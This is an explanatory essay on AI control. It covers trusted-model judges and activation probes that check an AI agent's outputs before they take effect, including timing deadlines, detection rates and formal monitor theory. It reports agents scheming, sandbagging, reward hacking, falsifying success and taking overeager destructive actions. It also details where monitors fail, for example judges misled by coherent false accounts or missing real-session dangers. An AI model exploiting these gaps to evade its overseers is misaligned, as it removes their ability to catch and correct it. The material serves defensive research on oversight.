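# Judging a Model's Outputs with a Trusted Model, and When an Internal Signal Can Take Its Place

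## What happens between a model's computation and its output taking effect?

An AI model that writes code, sends messages or moves money can do harm, either because a user has persuaded it to help with a crime or because its training went wrong in a way its operators have not noticed. One precaution is output monitoring, in which a second model that the operators trust judges the first model's output before it takes effect. The first is the monitored model and the second is the trusted model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every output this way could double the cost of running the monitored model if the trusted model is about as capable.

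Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that take less compute to obtain, among the numbers the monitored model computes internally while producing an output. Such an internal signal can replace the judge only if it comes early enough for a person or a program to act on it. "Early enough" is vague because a lot happens between the model's first computation and the output taking effect, for example when a payment leaves an account.

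### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes this basic scheme, in which each new token takes a complete pass through the network, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes in sequence. Servers can use shortcuts, for example having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to confirm in a single pass, but the text still grows from left to right.

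A pass runs through a stack of layers. At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the update at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms what is already at this position. After the last layer the model converts the list into one number per vocabulary item, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. (Some authors, including those of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), also call them representations.)

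The model processes the user's entire request before it produces any tokens of its own, so activations for the whole request exist before the reply begins. During the reply, the activations at a token's position come from processing that token, which the software must first have sampled. A score read from those activations therefore arrives after that token is sampled and, if the reading is quick, before the next one is.

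Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a classifier that works this way on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The classifier reads the 5,120 numbers that enter layer 26 (counting from zero), so its input is ready before the later layers of the same pass have run.

### How text becomes an action

An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a shell, a database, or an email account. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and feeds the result back into the conversation. The model may then make more requests before it produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

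A model's request to use a tool consists of tokens, like any other text it produces. In an example from Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The reply opens with a sentence about checking the weather. A second block then names a tool called get_weather, and the tool's argument arrives in pieces, including "San", " Francisc" and "o,". The message ends with a code meaning that the model is waiting for a tool. The whole message, including the request, is 89 tokens long.

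Nothing can run until the block closes, because a partial request is invalid. The application joins the fragments and parses them at the end. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* warns developers that a reply can hit its length limit in the middle of an argument, leaving a request they cannot execute. By default, the interface also holds back each argument until it is complete. A program that reads only the output text may therefore receive none of a long file until the model has finished writing it, although activations existed at every token.

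Who runs a tool determines who can check a call before it takes effect. If the application runs the tool, it can check the model's request before acting on it. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) describes a runtime built around this step, which separates the actions a model proposes from the execution that the host program authorises. For web search and some other tools, however, Anthropic's servers run the call, and the application usually learns of it after it has finished. A developer who monitored the responses would then be judging a call that had already run, while Anthropic could have stopped it beforehand.

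### What "before the output" can mean

Release is the moment an output takes effect, by reaching a user or by running as an action. The table lists it alongside the other moments people refer to when they say "before the output".

| Moment | What exists by then | What an intervention can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has processed the request | Activations for the whole request, no reply | The entire reply |
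| A pass is partway through the layers | Some of the activations for the latest token | The next token |
| The software samples a token | One more token, on the server | Delivery of that token |
| The message or tool call is complete | The full text, possibly still on the server | Execution, and delivery of anything held back |
| Release | Text in front of a user, or a running tool | Later steps |
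| The effect becomes hard to undo | A sent message, an overwritten record | At most, further damage |

The timing of these moments depends on the kind of output. A chat reply usually streams, so the reader sees its first sentence long before the message is complete. A tool call is sent only once it is complete. An alarm at the fortieth token of an 89-token tool call therefore comes in time to stop the call, but in a streamed reply of the same length, 39 tokens may already be on the reader's screen.

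Operators can hold back output until it has been scored, but users then wait longer. In serving tests by Alfano and colleagues, the receiving program released each token only after receiving its score. With 64 simultaneous users and the classifier sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Reasoning tokens come from the same sampling process as the answer, but the user need not see them, and Anthropic's interface can leave them out of the stream. An alarm during the reasoning thus comes after the model has written a lot of text but before anything takes effect. In one synthetic conversation from Alfano and colleagues' test set, a user presented the destruction of billing records as routine offboarding and asked an agent to overwrite a database file with random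 bytes. The classifier flagged the request even before the agent began to reply, then flagged the passage containing the agent's reasoning and the resulting command.

A system can also run a tool without releasing its effects. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that an effect "commits" when it becomes durable or visible from outside and the system can no longer automatically roll it back. Their system lets an agent change files in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole and commits or discards everything. On 45 workflows that they designed to go wrong, ordinary execution committed the forbidden effect every time, adapted versions of existing defences caught 14, and Cordon caught all 45. *Cordon* also describes a trade-off that applies to any monitor. An early check can block an action but has little evidence to go on. Waiting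 provides more evidence, but by then the monitor may be unable to prevent anything.

After release, the question is what anybody can still repair. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes:

- no effect
- restorable, where the old state is on record and nobody outside has seen the change
- compensable, where a further action gets to an acceptable equivalent at a known cost
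- hard to recover
- irreversible

Of the 536 tools in their registry, 333 are classed as harmless and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the registry's. Nearly all the rest were more severe. The experiments are more reliable than the labels, and they show how little time there can be to undo an action. In one database tool, an update became permanent before the call returned, so a later rollback command could not reverse it. Restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased whatever a colleague had added since. Deleting a public message has no effect on people who have already read it. *POLAR* (2026) checks reversibility before the tool call, on the grounds that one mistaken payment or booking can undo hours of correct work.

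### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at one position, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. In a toy model with only two activations, h = (2, −1), a probe with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 gives the sum 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. A linear probe on a single layer of Beam would have 5,120 weights and one constant. The classifier that Alfano and colleagues built is larger, with about 350,000 parameters, because it also keeps a memory of earlier tokens. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored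 model has to compute the activations anyway.

The weights come from labelled examples. Developers collect texts that they have marked harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), run each through the monitored model and store the activations. The model itself stays frozen, and training changes only w and b. For an example with score p, the error is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In the toy case the loss is 0.20 if the text was harmful and 1.70 if it was harmless. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss. Each example changes w in proportion to (y − p)h, so a harmful text with too low a score moves the weights towards its activations, and a harmless text with too high a score moves them away. The same method can be used for properties other than danger. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies it to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences,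 and adds a penalty on large weights, a standard guard against fitting quirks of the training set.

Labels also raise a timing problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at Anthropic to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their labels covered whole exchanges, but the model streams its replies, so the probe has to score every token, including early ones where nothing harmful has yet appeared. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one extreme score would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged, and they weighted the training towards the tokens that mattered most for the label.

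### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold and acts on everything above it. Suppose a probe scores nine texts. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful texts, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless texts, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every harmful text but also flags two harmless ones, which raises the false-alarm rate to 40%.

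AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has four harmful texts and five harmless ones, which makes 20 pairs. The harmful texts at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five harmless ones, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The harmful text therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

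A monitor with a high AUROC can still be of little use, because AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones no operator would accept. A false-alarm rate of just 1% would interrupt 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Some researchers therefore also report a partial AUROC, which covers only low false-alarm rates. The two measures can rank monitors in opposite orders. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher full AUROC than any of the three language models they compared it with, but a lower partial AUROC than all three.

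A false-alarm rate also depends on what one counts. The 2% in *AgentDecept* is per turn, and a harmless run of 20 turns would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Alfano and colleagues report both levels. At one setting, their probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations but 10.8% of harmless passages, mostly because it often fired on harmless-looking passages inside harmful conversations. (When they read those passages, many did look harmful, so some of the fault may lie with the labels.)

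A threshold chosen for one kind of text also can't safely be reused on another. At that same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and about 19% of the harmless conversations from one outside vendor, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem with probes for harmful requests. On a new set of prompts, those probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

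## How does one model judge another model's outputs?

Like a probe, an output monitor usually returns a score that operators compare with a threshold, but it bases that score on the monitored model's text. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) introduced using a trusted model as the monitor, to guard against models that might be working against their operators.

### From output to verdict

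*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of AI agents, uses a very simple monitor. Each time an agent writes a message or requests a tool call, the program sends only that item and a description of what to block to a small model, GPT-5 Nano. The model returns a score from 0 to 1 and a short justification. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the program refuses the tool call and tells the agent, or removes the message from the conversation. It logs every score so that operators can later work out which items a different threshold would have blocked.

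GPT-5 Nano receives no history in this design, which seriously limits its ability to judge outputs. For example, deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it and may be disastrous if not, but the command looks the same in both cases. Many judges therefore also receive the task and some of the earlier steps.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, then gave a 14-billion-parameter judge model only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text with or without the fault. Its recall on those faults still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it flagged the same share of the correct runs. Recall therefore means little without the false-alarm rate on comparable harmless cases.

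More text can also make a judge worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code before they run. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic put this material back, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to include the user's messages and the tool calls as a compromise, but if an agent is about to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge cannot check whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

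Auto mode removes the agent's written reasoning, which a judge needs to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 logs of agents at work and tested how well other models could spot bad behaviour in them. Access to the agent's reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, but it was key for detecting sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms. METR suspects this is because cheating appears in the code an agent submits, whereas underperformance often leaves no trace in the output.

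Operators also have to decide which actions to check. Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit code inside the user's project without a check, since the user can review and reverse those edits. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access by default, and a judge reviews only the actions that would go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

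Systems that use a judge therefore rarely just block an action. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the denial and can try something else, but after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in a person. A judge can also send only the unclear cases to a person. In one arrangement tested in *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), a model did this with requests for approval, and a person saw 25% of the requests. A judge can also replace the action. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), supervisor models watched agents do office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the step or, once per run, substitute a different action.

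### Why operators must be able to trust the judge

An honest judge still misses some harmful outputs, and operators can estimate what share by testing it on harmful examples. These tests can't rule out a judge that shares a misbehaving model's goal, because it could do well on all of them and still approve the one harmful output that mattered. Operators therefore call a judge "trusted" when they are confident it is not working against them, regardless of how accurate it is.

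How much operators need to trust the judging model depends on which risks they are worried about. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions someone planted in what it reads, or it has a goal of its own. A second copy of the same model can help with the first three, because the copy has a different assignment and need not have read the planted text. Trębacz and colleagues argue for this separation because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it tends to treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether an action should run. But if the model has a goal of its own, a copy may well share it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do.

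OpenAI has met this problem in code review, where the same underlying model writes code and checks it for faults. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that no clean test exists for whether such a reviewer goes easy on its own work. They instead compared how often its comments led the author to change the code. This happened 46% of the time for code written entirely by the model and 53% of the time for code written by people, which they considered similar enough to be reassuring. The reassurance is weak because a lenient reviewer would mainly leave faults unmentioned, and the comparison covers only the comments it made.

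The best judge that operators can trust is often weaker than the model it judges, because they have better grounds for trusting a less capable model. An older model has a longer record of tests and real use. A weaker model is also less able to recognise a test, make a plan and keep it hidden, so its good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence that it can be trusted. For both reasons, the newest and strongest model is the hardest to trust, and it is also the one that most needs checking.

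A judge model that isn't trying to deceive us can still be too quick to accept another model's account. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warnings from its investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used AI agents to read the logs and found that one of the models doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. METR added that its methods would not have held up if the reading agents had been deceptive.

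### Ten harmful outputs in 100,000

Suppose a service produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful outputs but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so less than 1% of its alerts are for harmful outputs.

If the staff can review only 200 alerts a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.2% of outputs. The operators can set the threshold by scoring a typical day's outputs and taking the 200th highest score. If recall stayed at 90%, the 200 alerts would contain 9 harmful outputs and 191 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.19%. But raising the threshold usually lowers recall too. At a recall of 60%, the staff would find only 6 of the 10 harmful outputs.

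The staff could instead keep the old threshold and open 200 of the 1,009 alerts at random, but they would find only 1.8 harmful outputs a day on average. The higher threshold is better as long as its recall stays above 18%.

A false-alarm rate this low is hard to measure. A test set of 1,000 harmless outputs would produce about two false alarms at a rate of 0.19%, too few to tell it apart from 0.1% or 0.4%. And a judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to move. Auto mode's judge is of this kind, so Anthropic adjusts it through its instructions and runs it in two stages. In the first, the judge gives a one-word verdict under orders to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the same model reasons before it decides. (A probe can also serve as a cheap first stage.)

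The table applies measured error rates to the invented service to show the effect of rarity. It does not rank the judges, because the rates come from different kinds of material.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful outputs caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented monitor | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 9.3 | 8,500 | 0.1% |
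| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 400 | 2% |
| Model judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 9.5 | 5,600 | 0.2% |

*StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on agents that go rogue, calculates that 60% of its judge's alerts would be real. That figure is correct for its test set, where 8.1% of runs were rogue, but harmful outputs are 810 times rarer in the invented service. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem in a working product from MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 model-based checks on its AI system. As real failures became rare, a 1% false-alarm rate was enough to overwhelm the analysts.

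Whether an alert is worth raising also depends on the stakes. In their work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues weigh what a correct alert saves against the cost of checking it and the damage done by a false one. If P is the chance that the alert is correct, S the saving, V the cost of checking and F the damage, an alert is worth raising when

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0, or P > (V + F) / (S + F)

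Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a real fault saves 1,000. An alert is then worth raising only if it has at least a 2.9% chance of being right. The invented monitor's alerts have a 0.9% chance, so they aren't worth raising. If catching a real fault saves 10,000 minutes instead, the threshold drops to 0.3% and the same alerts are worth raising.

This calculation assumes that reviewers stay attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who miss more as their workload grows, so a more cautious threshold can let more danger through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent that regularly asked for permission. At one point the vendor replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, and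 only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and people may take more care with their own projects than with a test environment. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason for caution about any plan that sends people many alerts. Denials that go back to the agent take much less human attention. In OpenAI's count, three actions in 10,000 ended with a question to the user, which would be 30 questions a day in the invented service.

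### Before release or afterwards

When a judge checks an output before release, the delay depends largely on how much the judge writes. The first stage of auto mode writes a single token. In the trials by Canale and Soulis, the top-scoring supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote an average of 5,906 tokens per check, although many of the actions it checked were only a line or two long. It made about ten checks per run, for a total of about 59,000 tokens.

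Estimates of how much compute a judge needs differ widely. In rounded figures from Fayyazi and colleagues, a language-model monitor uses roughly ten times the compute of the agent it watches. Trębacz and colleagues, however, found that a code reviewer could catch a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. One likely reason for the difference is that a reviewer reads a finished change once, while a monitor that checks every step may have to reread a growing history each time. Alfano and colleagues consider step-by-step checking by a second model often impractical because of this rereading.

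Checking outputs after release doesn't delay them. Operators can use a slow judge, read whole runs instead of single steps, and choose which runs to read. After finding a problem, they can still restore a file, close an abusive account or prevent the next incident, but they can't undo a password leak or a payment that nobody will return. Checking can also be expensive. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on models to read about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long, for the Hugging Face investigation.

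Some systems check the agent's work while the agent keeps running. *Cadence* (2026) describes one called Wink, in which a model inspects the work at fixed intervals. Checking in parallel avoids most of the delay, but a serious mistake can become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes.

Later checks are well suited to measuring how common a problem is, since an estimate does not require anyone to catch every case. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of what model judges miss in customer transactions, recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

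true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the invented service, the monitor flags 1.0089% of outputs, so the true rate is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 10 in 100,000. The estimate is exactly right even though almost all of the monitor's alerts are wrong. But it is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the operators believed that rate was 1.1% when it was really 1%, the formula would return a negative number. The correction is much more reliable when the problem is common.

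A judge that can explain a failure afterwards may not be as good at preventing one. Canale and Soulis tested this on 62 runs that were heading for failure. To score an intervention, they restored the simulated shop to its state just before the chosen step, inserted the replacement action and let the agent continue five times. From the resulting success rate, they subtracted the rate when the agent repeated its original action, so that the score excluded recoveries the agent would have made anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it had the whole run and the information that it had failed, and by 30.6 points when it judged the same runs live, without the outcome.

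GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it had not overlooked the failures. But it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between the two tests. The most effective live supervisor stepped in on 59 of the 62 failing runs but raised the success rate by only 45.5 points. All the agents were making honest mistakes, so the trials provide little evidence about supervising a model that is trying to cause harm.

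### How reliable are model judges?

On METR's logs, the best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. When Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. They conclude that such judges are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the logs, so a system that relies on a judge also needs a rule for when the judge gives no verdict.

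These results may overstate how well the judges perform. METR produced its sandbagging examples by telling a model to underperform and then editing the instruction out of the model's reasoning, and it warns that the resulting behaviour is often obvious.

In the companies' own tests, real cases also appear harder to judge than synthetic ones. Auto mode's full pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few real cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. OpenAI's judge denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks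 that planted instructions to run code, reveal secrets or upload data. Deliberate attempts to mislead it, both by people and by automated tools, still sometimes succeeded, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

Judges do worse when the evidence is spread over a long log. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed well with people on narrow points, such as whether an agent had tampered with its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action from start to finish and combining the results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of runs by agents that operate mobile phones.

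Much simpler tools sometimes do better than a model judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. A classifier that weighs how distinctive each word is found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best model judge, for the same amount of human review, and ran 3,300 times faster. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same kind of work, so the result does not show that it would catch an unfamiliar problem.

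There are also harms that nobody could detect from a single output. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, considers a service that holds many customers' data and sometimes gives one customer's details to another. If the reply contains a plausible address, nothing in it reveals whose address it is. Xu expresses the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of leaks a monitor blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. For any monitor that reads one exchange,

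balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if leaking and clean replies are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0, even a perfect reader can do no better than toss a coin.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

*FormalJudge* (2026) tested how a gap in ability between judge and agent affects the judge's detection of deception in the agent's logs. It used four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and paired every size as judge with every size as agent. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. Letting the judge reason at length did not consistently help, because the larger agents' accounts were coherent even when false.

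The gap in ability between the judge and the model it judges matters less on some tasks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's disagreement as a sign that an answer was wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a judge of the same size from a different family worked as well as a much stronger one. Stronger judges did better on TriviaQA, where the model must recall an answer without options to choose from and a judge cannot correct a fact it does not know.

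Better access to the evidence helps a model judge outputs. Trębacz and colleagues' code reviewer found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the changed lines. In the *ReplayRCA* trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights, was statistically indistinguishable from the best live supervisor, and both wrote more before each decision than the other models did. Training can also improve small models. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that a trained 27-billion-parameter model detected scheming better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller commercial models that were given only instructions.

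Sometimes the judge only needs to be told what to look for. Xu included an easy version of the leak test, in which the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged 60.9%, barely better than guessing. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average rose to 83.8%, from 58.9% in a comparable run without that instruction. The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and newer ones may need less prompting. The instruction made no difference when the leaked value looked normal. For those cases, Xu ran the request again with the other customers' data changed and gave the judge both replies and a rule for comparing them, which brought accuracy to 90%. Accuracy stayed at chance when the judge was asked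 to imagine the second run instead.

Operators can also give a weak model an easier job. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used weak models to criticise a stronger model's answers instead of grading them, and the stronger model improved. This method doesn't produce a verdict on whether to release an output, but the one in *FormalJudge* does. It adds formal verification, which tests a log against precisely stated requirements. Accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent, and even the 7-billion-parameter judge did well at judging the largest agent. However, someone has to state the requirements precisely, which is much easier for a spending limit than for what a user meant by "clean up".

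## Why must an internal signal come before the output it replaces?

To replace a judge that checks outputs before release, an internal signal has to arrive while a person or an automated system can still act on it. The judge can prevent harm even if it is slow, because the system holds each output until the judge has finished. An internal signal might arrive too late. For example, a probe might correctly flag a payment just after the money has left the account, too late to prevent the loss.

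### The timing condition

The timing condition puts this requirement in one line:

t_signal + d_decision + d_intervention ≤ t_release

Time zero is when the model begins to write the output. The score becomes available at t_signal, which includes the time needed to compute it. t_signal can be negative if the probe reads the activations before the model starts writing. d_decision is the delay between having the score and deciding how to respond. d_intervention is the time the chosen response takes to work, for instance to cancel a tool call or close a connection. t_release is when the output takes effect.

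Suppose a model writes a 60-token tool call at 50 tokens a second, and the call runs as soon as it is complete, after 1.2 seconds. A program reacts to alarms immediately and needs 0.1 seconds to cancel a call. If the alarm comes at token 20, after 0.4 seconds, the program cancels the call at 0.5 seconds, 0.7 seconds before it would have run. If the alarm comes at token 60, the call is already starting, and the cancellation comes 0.1 seconds too late. The alarm must come by token 55 to stop the call.

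In that example the decision takes no time. The table shows how the deadline moves when it does, again with invented figures.

| Who decides after the alarm | Time to decide | Latest useful alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program with a fixed threshold | 0 seconds | Token 55 |
| A model that gives a short verdict | 0.5 seconds | Token 30 |
| A model that reasons first | 1.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds before the call begins |
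| A person | 20 seconds | 18.9 seconds before the call begins |

An output monitor cannot start reading the complete call until 1.2 seconds have passed. If its verdict takes another 0.5 seconds, it meets the condition only because the operators postpone release, which delays every call, harmful or not, by at least half a second. With an early signal, the check can happen while the model is still writing, so harmless calls need not wait.

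A long task contains many releases, and each has its own deadline. *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, gives the example of an unauthorised transfer. At step 6, the agent makes a selection that conflicts with a number it should have matched. No money has moved, but a monitor now has grounds to block the transfer. It must do so before step 9, when pressing "Confirm" would execute the transfer. If the agent had also disclosed private information during the task, there would be a separate deadline for blocking that disclosure.

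*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks the first step in each unsafe run at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. The last two can differ because a run may break the policy some time before it harms anyone. The reward used to train a monitor depends on these three points. The monitor is penalized for intervening before there is any sign of danger. Between the first sign and the violation, it gets the most reward for asking for clarification. At the last step where the harm is preventable, it is rewarded only for stopping the run, and it gets no reward for intervening later.

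In both studies, the window starts when the evidence appears in the agent's visible record. An internal signal could in principle make it start sooner, but can't make it end later.

### Detecting a fault before the forbidden action

Computer scientists studied this requirement long before language models could use tools. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is "about to violate" a policy. One example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file, and if the program has, the monitor stops it at its next attempt to send.

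Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules against some bad event that nothing later can repair. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of a program accessing a restricted file, because there is no way to "un-access" it. Such monitors cannot enforce a rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for. The seller could still deliver after any delay, so there is no particular step at which the monitor should halt the program.

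Monitors also need control over what they are supposed to stop. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor can detect that the limit is approaching, but it cannot stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. A developer has the same problem with a web search that runs on the provider's servers, because only the provider can stop the search, no matter how early the alarm comes.

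Engineers who design controllers for machines call a system diagnosable if an observer can detect every fault within a fixed number of further events. But a stuck valve may cause an explosion before that many events have occurred. In *Safe diagnosability of discrete event systems*, Paoli and Lafortune therefore introduced a stricter property that requires the observer to detect the fault before the system carries out a forbidden sequence of actions.

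Even that leaves out the response. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, added the requirement that some event the controller can disable must remain between detection and the forbidden sequence. They call this safe controllability. The order of events is then:

fault → detection → an event the controller can disable → forbidden action

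For an AI agent, the fault might be that the model has started on a harmful task. Detecting this raises the alarm, and the event to disable is the host program's execution of the tool call. The alarm must come before the execution, and the timing condition expresses this requirement in seconds. The analogy is imperfect because the engineers' detector raises an alarm only when every explanation of what it has observed includes the fault, while a probe returns a score that can miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

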